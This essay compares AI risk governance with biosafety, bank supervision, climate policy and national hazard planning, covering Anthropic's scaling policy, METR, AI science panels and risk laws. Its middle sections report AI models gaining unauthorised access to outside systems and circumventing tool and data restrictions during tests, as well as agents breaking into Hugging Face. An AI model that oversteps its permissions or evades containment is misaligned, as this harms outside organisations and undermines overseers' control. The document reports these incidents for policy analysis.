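Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model. Most definitions of a global catastrophe set a far higher threshold. The company treated a model as needing level 3 if it made deliberate catastrophe substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. It promised to pause training before a model became too capable for the security measures in place.

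### Writing levels for systems nobody has built

Biologists can name the germs that belong at each biosafety level because those germs have already made people ill. Anthropic's higher AI levels had to cover systems that nobody had built, so the company was guessing at both the danger and the remedy. It acknowledged this in the policy, comparing the task to "building the airplane while flying it". Rather than define every level in advance, it promised to define level 4 before it trained any model that needed level 3, and to define later levels in the same way.

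Under that arrangement, a company did not have to claim to know more than it did. But it could not start building safeguards that might take years without knowing what they were. A company that defines a level shortly before one of its own models reaches it, with customers waiting, also has a reason to choose safeguards it can already put in place.

When a new virus closely resembles a level 4 germ, American laboratories keep it at level 4 until they know enough to reassign it. This works because related viruses tend to behave alike. An AI model's predecessor is a less reliable guide to how the new model will behave, because the developer built the new one to do things the old one could not.

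The two systems also differ in when they allow downgrades. Biologists may relax the rules for a germ once there is a vaccine. Anthropic likewise allowed a model to move down a level if defences improved, but also if dangerous information became more widely available from other sources. This follows from measuring the risk a model adds, but it means that Anthropic could relax its safeguards even as the world became more dangerous. To avoid a race to the bottom, the company ruled out citing other firms' language models as grounds for a downgrade.

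### From levels to arguments

The first large revision, in October 2024, brought the policy closer to biosafety practice in one respect. A biosafety level describes a laboratory's precautions, but people had used "ASL-3" to mean both a set of safeguards and the models that needed them. Anthropic now used the term only for safeguards and set separate thresholds for the abilities that would require them. But it also replaced pre-specified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because a fixed test might miss a new danger.

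In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each AI Safety Level before reaching the one below, because it had decided that thresholds do not naturally come in matching groups. A model might be close to helping with biological weapons but far from automating research, whereas a single scale implies that dangers rise together.

Anthropic first applied Level 3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Although it had not established that the model had done so, it applied the level as a precaution, much as a laboratory does with an unfamiliar virus. The safeguards included stronger protection of the model's weights and automatic filters for questions and answers about such weapons.

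Eight days earlier, a version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) with a narrower security standard had taken effect. The company no longer required level 3 to stop sophisticated insiders or any employee working for a foreign state. It reasoned that the main danger was a trick that let many users get past the filters, and that theft by a few employees would have little effect on that danger. That may be right, but the timing shows the problem with a developer setting the standard it is about to meet.

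In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Anthropic (2026) said the old version had pushed it to build the level 3 filters, but that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. Governments had also moved slowly. One company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards suited to higher levels, such as security against the most capable foreign spies, which RAND had called "currently not possible".

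The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its promise to delay a highly capable model now applies mainly when it has a clear lead, with no competitor about to build anything similar, or when it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have good safeguards, in which case it will match those safeguards. It may still pause at other times but does not promise to. Under a similar policy, a virology laboratory might handle a lethal virus without the proper suits because another laboratory was doing so.

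Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticises Anthropic for abandoning commitments, including its commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* is milder, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than promises the company would not keep, and that the effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks since 2023. Anthropic's defence has some merit, because a pause by one developer may not reduce the total risk if the others continue. In biosafety, funders and regulators avoid this problem by applying the same rules to rival laboratories, but AI companies have no equivalent system.

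Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps little of the biological model. It still uses "ASL-3" for protections already in place, mostly against chemical and biological weapons. For future models, it calls a list of required controls "overly rigid" and asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. That approach is closer to reactor licensing than to a biosafety manual. The policy keeps the principle that safeguards should grow with danger, but that principle is general enough to have come from almost any branch of engineering.

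One of the new thresholds has no counterpart in biology, because it applies to a trend rather than to a physical sample that a biosafety officer could classify. It concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and Anthropic counts it as met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The two statements are consistent because the first concerns the company's rate of progress and the second concerns a single model.

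### When AI tests reached the live internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which containment failed and Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that customers' versions have.

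A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported a wider and milder set of cases on live websites, some run by American government agencies. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, and got around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. The company judged the effects minimal and the actions significantly less serious than the earlier ones. It suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations.

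The four hacking cases resemble a laboratory leak in that an ordinary mistake defeated the containment during work meant to make the technology safer, and responsibility was split between two organisations. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site in southern England, probably through leaking drains, after the organisations there disagreed about who should pay to repair them. Policies that grade the danger of a germ or a model do not address faults such as a broken pipe or a wrong network setting, which require routine inspection.

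Anthropic discovered these cases late, as happens with many leaks. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did in tests, and found three cases. That search had missed some transcripts, and the fourth case, from January 2026, came to light only in August, when staff were gathering material to share with METR. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

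Investigators of a biological leak usually lack such records and have to reconstruct events from logbooks, memories and the genes of the escaped germ. But when Claude is used to review Claude's conduct, the reviewer might share any tendency the reviewed model has to hide something, because both belong to the same model family.

The most important difference from a leak is that nothing capable of spreading escaped. The models acted on other people's computers but ran on machines where staff could shut them down. A virus outside the laboratory multiplies without further help. The theft of a model's weights, or a model copying itself elsewhere, would be closer to a leak, and the 2023 policy had listed both as containment risks.

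Claude also sometimes worked around an obstacle on purpose, which a germ cannot do, though apparently to finish a task rather than to escape. Developers therefore have to monitor what a model attempts as well as strengthen its containment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that detects aggressive attempts to probe or leave a test environment, blocks them before they take effect and alerts a person.

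Containment works in biology because scientists can learn what they need from a dangerous germ such as Ebola while it stays in the lab, and they don't plan to release it afterwards. AI companies build models to release them, and many customers want the models to use the same live websites that caused the trouble. Cutting off the internet during tests protects outsiders but makes the tests less like ordinary use. Containment can give a developer time to study a model, but someone must still decide whether it is safe to release.

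### Bank examiners

Banks are a closer match in this respect because they keep serving customers while examiners inspect them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. He cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive this access, and compared the team's members to resident bank examiners. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

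Finance is not on the usual list of global catastrophic risks, so the comparison with bank examiners suggests that a developer looking for workable oversight did not feel confined to that list. But the comparison depends on the examiners' powers. Banks must admit them by law, and their agencies can order a bank to change its practices or stop a line of business, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

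Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues from this that METR cannot do a regulator's job. Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time, and Gyges considers the group too small and too close to the industry. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a building that hosts some of them. METR's predecessor also advised on the original safety policy. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

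The first published results show both the value and the limits of the arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely but warns that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal and outline what was missing, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

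American bank examiners tell the public even less, because their reports are confidential by law. The public relies on them to act on what they find. METR cannot give orders, so it depends much more on publication, and every redaction weakens its main source of pressure. Legal powers don't guarantee effective supervision, however. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its own supervisors had failed to grasp how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough about the problems they did find.

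Outside scrutiny can help even without the power to punish. Anthropic found its fourth hacking case because it had to assemble records for someone else to read. If a law guaranteed evaluators access and let a regulator act on their findings, oversight of AI companies would be much closer to bank examination than it is when evaluators need an invitation.

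## Climate change as a model: expert panels, corporate doubt and collective action

Climate scientists had to establish what was happening to the whole planet and then get nearly 200 governments to accept their findings. People who want governments to agree about AI have studied how the scientists did this.

CSER and GCRI both had climate change on their lists from the start, but AI governance borrowed fewer policies from it than from nuclear weapons. Hatz finds that nuclear models dominate proposals for governing AI, particularly those about global catastrophe and international security. Climate change appears in the same review as one of many things people have compared with AI, along with the invention of fire and first contact with aliens.

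The difference probably has several causes. Researchers who feared a sudden disaster from a few laboratories had more use for rules about guarding a few dangerous sites than for rules about billions of sources of emissions. Climate change already had many specialists, so effective altruists, who looked for neglected problems, had less reason to join the field and learn its policies. Climate policy's record is also discouraging, with yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels up by more than half since 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment.

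### How the climate panel writes a report

That panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), dates from 1988. Its authors assess what other scientists have published, and the panel does no research of its own. One recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023).

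Experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, then experts and governments comment on the second. The authors answer the comments in writing, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). Governments also send written comments on the final draft of a short summary for policymakers, then meet to go through it line by line. The scientists who wrote the summary attend to make sure that no change contradicts the underlying chapters. Governments do not discuss every line of the chapters themselves, but give them what a second IPCC fact sheet (2024) calls "acceptance", which means agreeing that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced.

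Line-by-line approval gives each government a chance to weaken the summary. When governments met over a recent one, Finland tried to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the line did not appear, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. But *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) points out that the procedure also gives governments ownership of the findings. Ministers cannot easily dismiss a sentence that their own delegates approved.

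### Two panels for AI

In July 2023 Ho and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI and named the IPCC as a possible model. Ho's co-authors included Allan Dafoe, formerly of FHI, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In 2018 Canada and France had already announced an AI panel inspired by the IPCC, so the idea did not depend on the catastrophic-risk centres. That panel became a forum called the Global Partnership on AI.

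In November 2023, governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, agreed to support an international scientific report, and Bengio became its chair. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a separate panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
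| Subject | Climate science, effects and possible responses | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military |
| Who writes it? | Hundreds of scientists | A chair and a team of more than 30 | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly |
| Do governments approve the text? | Yes, the summary line by line | No, but their nominees comment on drafts | No |
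| How often? | Every six or seven years | About once a year, with updates | Once a year, with short briefs |
| Main publications by late 2026 | Six assessments | An interim report in 2024, full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, two updates in late 2025 | A preliminary report in July 2026 and a first brief in September, with a full report due in 2027 |

All three bodies avoid telling governments which policies to choose. The AI bodies differ from the IPCC mainly in giving governments no control over the wording. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that its writers had full discretion, while advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations gave only technical feedback.

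Countries found it harder to agree on the UN panel's independence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* recounts that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Countries widely agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance, although four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American ones.

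The AI reports are quicker to produce because they are independent of governments, but no government has to endorse them. The Safety Report's list of those who nominated advisers in 2026 includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are. American delegates with a veto might have weakened the text, but they might also have felt bound by the version they approved.

The two AI bodies also overlap more than they seem to. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel served as senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites the Safety Report for some of its central points, including the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act before they have good evidence or wait until it may be too late. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) relays advice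 from Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis to produce several complementary reports with varied contributors. Governments should not treat agreement between the two existing reports as independent confirmation.

### Measurements that go out of date

A report that takes six years is useful only if its subject changes slowly. In 1979 an American scientific panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same likely range in 2013 and narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021. An official who relied on an outdated assessment would therefore not have been badly wrong.

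AI does not meet this condition. According to the UN's preliminary report, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Once every model scores nearly 100% on a test, researchers can no longer use it to distinguish capable models from better ones, so they must keep replacing their tests as well as repeating their measurements.

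The same report cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the figure in a yearly report would be too low by a factor of three to eight when the next report came out, and by a factor of more than a thousand after six years.

The Safety Report's leaders reached a similar view from experience. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they published an update between editions. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources dates that update to 15 October 2025 (*First key update*, 2025) and a second to 25 November (*Second key update*, 2025).

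Ho and colleagues warned in 2023 that an AI panel with members chosen by governments would have no established discipline like climate science to protect it from political interests. They thought a panel with broad political representation might fail to reach consensus, and that smaller, less formal groups of advisers might cope better with rapid change. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) instead proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, organise the effort to build consensus, using the IPCC's process as a guide.

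Some knowledge about AI stays useful longer than test scores do, and the UN panel's first brief shows how a panel might focus on it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel released its brief on 21 September. In the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that three conditions had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. An account of how such conditions combine could remain useful after the agents involved are obsolete.

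The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, and it separates what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do. But briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, and the panel released this one unedited. The IPCC's many rounds of review would have caught more mistakes but probably taken years.

### Oil companies and AI companies

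The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute drew a warning from climate change that AI companies might play down their risks as fossil fuel companies did. Exxon's scientists were predicting global warming fairly accurately by the early 1980s, yet the company later paid for advertisements that stressed uncertainty in the science. Such a campaign can delay a tax or an emissions limit by making the danger look doubtful, even if it convinces no one that the planet is safe.

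The heads of leading AI companies have warned that their technology might cause human extinction, a warning no large oil company gave about its own product in the 1980s. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, though it left out climate change.

Critics reply that AI companies can warn about future systems while resisting rules for present ones. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. The industry was divided, though, and Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Warnings can also be good for an AI company's business, whereas an oil company has nothing to gain by drawing attention to carbon dioxide. A chief executive who says that AI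 may one day outwit humanity is also telling investors how powerful the product could become.

Opposing a bill or expressing doubt does not prove bad faith. Oil companies that stressed uncertainty in the 1990s were contradicting a growing body of published science, but experts with no stake in AI companies still disagree about the risk of extinction from AI. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) often avoided confident views because a scientific consensus was "still being forged". A developer that calls the risk of an AI takeover uncertain may therefore be right.

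The comparison is more useful for claims about models already in use. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* thought developers had strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to understate the risks of their systems. They noted that the IPCC had faced similar pressure from governments and that its reports had tended to understate how fast the climate would change.

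University scientists could contradict the oil industry because anyone can sample the air, but outsiders have much less access to AI systems. According to the UN's preliminary report, companies largely design the safety tests used to evaluate them, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Assurance of safety therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill". A company that can keep unwelcome findings to itself does not need to spread doubt about them, so outside access of the kind METR has at Anthropic is more important than another public warning.

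### Carbon budgets and compute limits

Carbon dioxide emissions can be budgeted because their warming effects add up. The IPCC estimated in 2021 that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the Earth by about 0.45°C. From the start of 2020, the world could emit roughly another 500 billion tonnes and keep an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. At about 40 billion tonnes a year, that budget would last twelve and a half years. A tonne has the same effect whoever emits it, though governments disagree bitterly about how to share the budget.

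Compute is AI's closest equivalent to a tonne of carbon, because officials can count chips and estimate how much processing a training run uses. Ho and colleagues mention proposals for developers to register their training runs, which they compare with countries' self-reporting under the 2015 Paris climate agreement. But a compute limit, like the chip limits borrowed from nuclear controls, would have to keep falling as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A carbon budget does not need to be tightened for this reason, because better technology does not make a tonne of carbon dioxide more harmful.

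A more basic difference is that a single holdout could matter far more in AI. If a country responsible for 2% of emissions rejects a climate agreement, the others can still deal with the other 98%, but one AI developer might cause a catastrophe alone. Suppose that 20 developers each train one powerful system a year. Nineteen are careful and each run a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, while one is reckless and runs a 10% risk. The total risk is about 12% a year. It would fall only to 10% if all the careful developers stopped work, but to 2% if the reckless one adopted their precautions instead.

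Economists call climate change an *aggregate effort* problem, because the result depends on everyone's combined effort, and the AI example a *weakest link* problem, because the result depends on the most dangerous project. An AI agreement that most of the world signs may achieve little if it leaves out that project, while one between a few governments could achieve a great deal if it covers the project.

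The contrast is not absolute. Enough warming could push an ice sheet past the point of recovery, so some tonnes of emissions may do more harm than others. And under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, AI risk builds up much as emissions do.

### Summits with and without a treaty

Governments have held yearly climate conferences since 1995, under a treaty they agreed in 1992. The conferences are often disappointing, but each one starts from existing commitments, and countries have to report what they have done. The AI summits, at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, have no such treaty. The UN panel counts them among venues that are each "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

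The summits have produced company pledges similar to the national pledges under the Paris Agreement. At Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, as Anthropic had already done. Each developer decides which risks are unacceptable, just as each country sets its own target under the agreement. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from fuel sales and satellite data, so they are likely to detect a false report. But the UN panel found no standard evaluation or external verification of the thresholds that developers set for themselves.

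A more permanent forum is forming at the UN. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 to hear the panel's preliminary findings, according to the UN (2026) announcement of their release. The next is due in New York in May 2027, according to a UN (2026) notice. This pairing of a scientific panel with regular talks is the closest AI governance has come to the climate arrangement. But its mandate excludes military AI, and the talks have no equivalent of an emissions target to negotiate.

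IAPS's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* treats a shared scientific understanding as an important first step towards collective action, citing experience with climate change. That experience also shows that action can be slow to follow. Governments had an authoritative assessment of global warming in 1990, but emissions kept rising because cutting them was expensive and most of the benefits went to other people.

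### Useful products and shared blame

Climate change is a better guide than nuclear weapons to how limits on AI would affect the public. Few voters would notice if their government dismantled half its missiles, but a limit on AI, like a limit on coal, would take something useful from people who have done nothing wrong. The UN's preliminary report estimates that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. Any government that restricts it will have to answer to some of them, as well as to the companies.

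Climate change and AI both raise disputes about fairness between countries. Rich countries burned most of the fossil fuel, and poorer ones resent demands to give up the same growth. In AI, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters, and China has 15%. The UN panel warns that poorer countries are more exposed to AI misuse because they have fewer means of coping with it. Climate negotiators have tried to ease such grievances with money, and the UN Secretary-General has proposed a Global Fund on AI. A nuclear-style agreement among the leading powers could leave poorer countries out entirely.

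Climate change also shows how harm can come from many ordinary decisions with no villain, as it would in gradual disempowerment. But the idea that responsibility is diffuse can suit those who bear the most of it. BP helped to popularise the "carbon footprint" in the 2000s with advertising that invited people to calculate their own. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a related complaint about the panel's preliminary report, which defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. He observes that elsewhere the report traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

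Far fewer people make those decisions than produce the world's emissions, since private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. The ozone layer may be a better precedent in this respect, and Ho and colleagues also list its scientific panel as a model. A few chemical companies made most of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production. The agreement was much easier to accept, and later to strengthen, because the companies could sell substitutes. AI developers have no safer substitute ready that does everything their most capable models do.

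## How the list entered law and government planning

Governments kept lists of hazards long before anyone studied existential risk. In *all-hazards planning*, officials compare floods, epidemics, power cuts and attacks in one assessment and write plans that work for several of them, since people need water and shelter whatever the cause of the emergency. Officials can add AI to such a list without accepting any theory of superintelligence. The multi-hazard centres therefore had an obvious way to influence government planning, though at first they used it mostly for hazards other than AI.

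### From Oxford to the emergency planners

In 2014 the annual report of Britain's chief scientific adviser included a chapter on existential risk, which Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh count among the first steps at the policy level. Sandberg says that Toby Ord and his FHI colleague Nick Beckstead wrote the chapter.

Finland's foreign ministry then supported a report on diplomacy and existential risk, which FHI launched at the Finnish embassy in London in February 2017. The University of Oxford's *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report* (2017) names pandemics, extreme climate change and nuclear war as three of the most pressing risks. The report's three main recommendations, none of which concerned AI, were to plan internationally for the worst pandemics, to set rules for research on geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), and to formally recognise the value of protecting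 humanity's future. Diplomats already had treaties and agencies for disease and the climate, which they could use to act on advice about those subjects.

AI had moved up by June 2021, when Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021), in *Future Proof*, advised the British government on "extreme risks", their term for global catastrophic and existential risks together. They concentrated on biosecurity and AI because climate change and nuclear security already received much more attention from policymakers. They also rated the government's attention to each subject, from green (extensive) to red (almost none). They rated biosecurity between amber and red, and AI amber.

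Their five recommendations on AI were modest: officials should track progress in the field, hire technical experts, test the security of AI systems throughout their use, update the military definition of autonomous weapons, and keep AI out of nuclear command. The three with published costs came to a total of £2.3 million a year. A separate proposal was to spend £35 million a year on computing power for socially useful projects and safety research. None of these proposals would have restricted developers, and only the advice on nuclear command depended on another hazard on the list.

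Eleven people from FHI, CSER and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, wrote the report. Sandberg recalls that a minister mentioned it favourably in a speech and that several junior FHI researchers took temporary posts in government. In 2023 the UN's disaster risk office, UNDRR, published *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a study of hazards that could grow into global catastrophes. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance paid for the study's literature review and survey.

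Some in government doubted that a longer list was the answer. In 2021 a House of Lords committee argued that Britain should build general resilience rather than keep trying to forecast separate risks, according to a summary in PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks*. The Government of Canada's *Global Existential Risks* (2023) describes growing scepticism about the whole subject after controversies over some of its leading figures and donors.

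### The American act of 2022

In June 2022 Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced a bill that would require the American government to assess global catastrophic risks. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) cites the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021) to explain which risks exist. The foundation's report has chapters on weapons of mass destruction, climate change, ecological collapse, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and AI. The senators described AI as a potential emerging risk that might arise from technology "being abused", which suggests they had misuse in mind.

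Congress passed a version of the bill that December as part of the annual defence law. In the definitions quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, a global catastrophic risk is a risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, and an existential risk is a risk of human extinction. The definition of existential risk is narrower than Bostrom's, so if AI took permanent control but everyone survived, that would be at most a global catastrophe under the act.

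The act required an assessment, then a strategy for keeping civilians alive after a catastrophe, then a national exercise to test it. It placed no duties on private companies, including AI developers.

### The assessment for Homeland Security

RAND researchers carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the published research on six hazards, looking ahead 30 years. It describes the likelihood of each hazard, the quality of the evidence, and whether the risk would change over the next decade, but does not rank the hazards or reduce them to one score.

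| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Few observations and little rigorous modelling | Increasing, by an unknown amount |
| Asteroids and comets | Global devastation about once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomy | Constant or decreasing |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Increasing |
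| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Increasing |
| Pandemics | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones and laboratory accidents | Increasing |
| Supervolcanoes | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, less clear what they do globally | Constant |

"Deeply uncertain" is a technical term here for cases in which analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, which model to use, which probabilities to put into it, or how to value the results. Willis and colleagues cited surveys in which AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome was 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2022, but they treated these estimates as opinions. Their summary table lists AI risk as increasing, but they write in the text that the uncertainty is too large to determine any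 change with confidence.

They thought AI differed from the other five hazards because it has no physical effect of its own. An asteroid hits the ground and a virus makes people ill, but AI makes other disasters more likely or worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". It might give a president a false warning of a nuclear attack, help someone design a pathogen, or cause financial losses too quickly for people to stop them. As an example of such losses, they cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because of a fault in new software.

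They gave loss of control much less weight. They found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take over within 30 years, and described the theories about how it might cause a catastrophe as thought exercises. This does not show that the risk is small, because if nobody can agree on a model, evidence against a takeover is lacking too.

The format of the assessment probably contributed to this result. A planner starts with an event and asks how many people it would hurt and what they would need afterwards. Loss of control has no standard event, so AI appeared mainly as something that changes the estimates for the other hazards. Willis and colleagues also marked recovery from an AI disaster as "not applicable", because nobody knew what there would be to recover from. But they said AI would act through wars, epidemics and failing power grids, and the food stocks, medical supplies and civil defence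 they recommended for those disasters would also be useful if AI had caused them.

They were bolder about prevention. Their options for AI included pausing its development until safety protocols exist, which no American law has since required.

### AI in Britain's risk register

Britain publishes a National Risk Register, the public version of a secret assessment. AI first appeared in the 2023 edition, which described its effects as "spanning chronic and acute", according to Tech Monitor. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), a separate study published in July, covers 26 long-term problems. Since then, the government has classed AI mainly as a chronic risk.

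The classification affects how the government plans for a risk. For an acute risk, officials write a scenario and estimate its impact and its likelihood over the next two to five years, and emergency services plan for it. A chronic risk is a continuing pressure, such as climate change or an ageing population, with no scenario of its own. In February 2026 the government received a parliamentary question about whether the next register would include scenarios of AI loss of control. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that all risks were under review and that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk.

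The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) followed on 14 July. Defence Online (2026) reports that it added seven risks, including interference in democracy, cyberattacks on water supplies, data infrastructure and police systems, and a "digital resilience failure" based on the worldwide computer outage of July 2024. In its reasons for the update, the government said that AI makes cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common, which is close to RAND's view of AI as an amplifier.

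Eight weeks later, in *Artificial intelligence update*, AI minister Narayan (2026) told Parliament about several cases that summer in which AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had each reported such incidents. Narayan added that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

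These incidents strengthen the case for an acute scenario. Planners could base it on agents that spread through computer networks and resist removal, as in RAND's exercise for an American president, without imagining a superintelligence. The argument against it is that the register already covers large digital failures, and hospitals and water companies would prepare for any of them in much the same way. That is reasonable for the first few days, but less so for deciding who has the authority to shut down a data centre, a question that did not arise in the 2024 outage.

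### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

A law that binds companies needs a definition that a court can apply, unlike a risk register, which advises planners. American and European officials wrote several such definitions between 2023 and 2025, and all of them featured weapons prominently.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered AI models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples: "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The threshold was only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so the order treated biology as dangerous at a thousandth of the scale. President Trump revoked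 the order in January 2025.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk by its results as well as its causes. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June, which uses a similar concept called "critical harm". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines "systemic risk" broadly, as large-scale effects on health, safety, rights or society. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the act, lists four such risks. The fourth, harmful manipulation, has no counterpart in the American definitions.

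| | Executive order (2023) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | No number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | No number |
| Money | No number | More than $1 billion in damage | At least $1 billion in damage | No number |
| CBRN weapons | Making them easier for non-experts | Expert-level help in making or releasing them | Their creation or use | Enabling attacks or accidents |
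| Cyberattack | Yes | If the model acts without meaningful human oversight | If the model acts alone and the act would be a crime | Yes |
| Loss of control | Evading oversight by deception | Evading its developer or user | No separate entry | Yes, including failure to shut a model down |

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it much closer to California's law.

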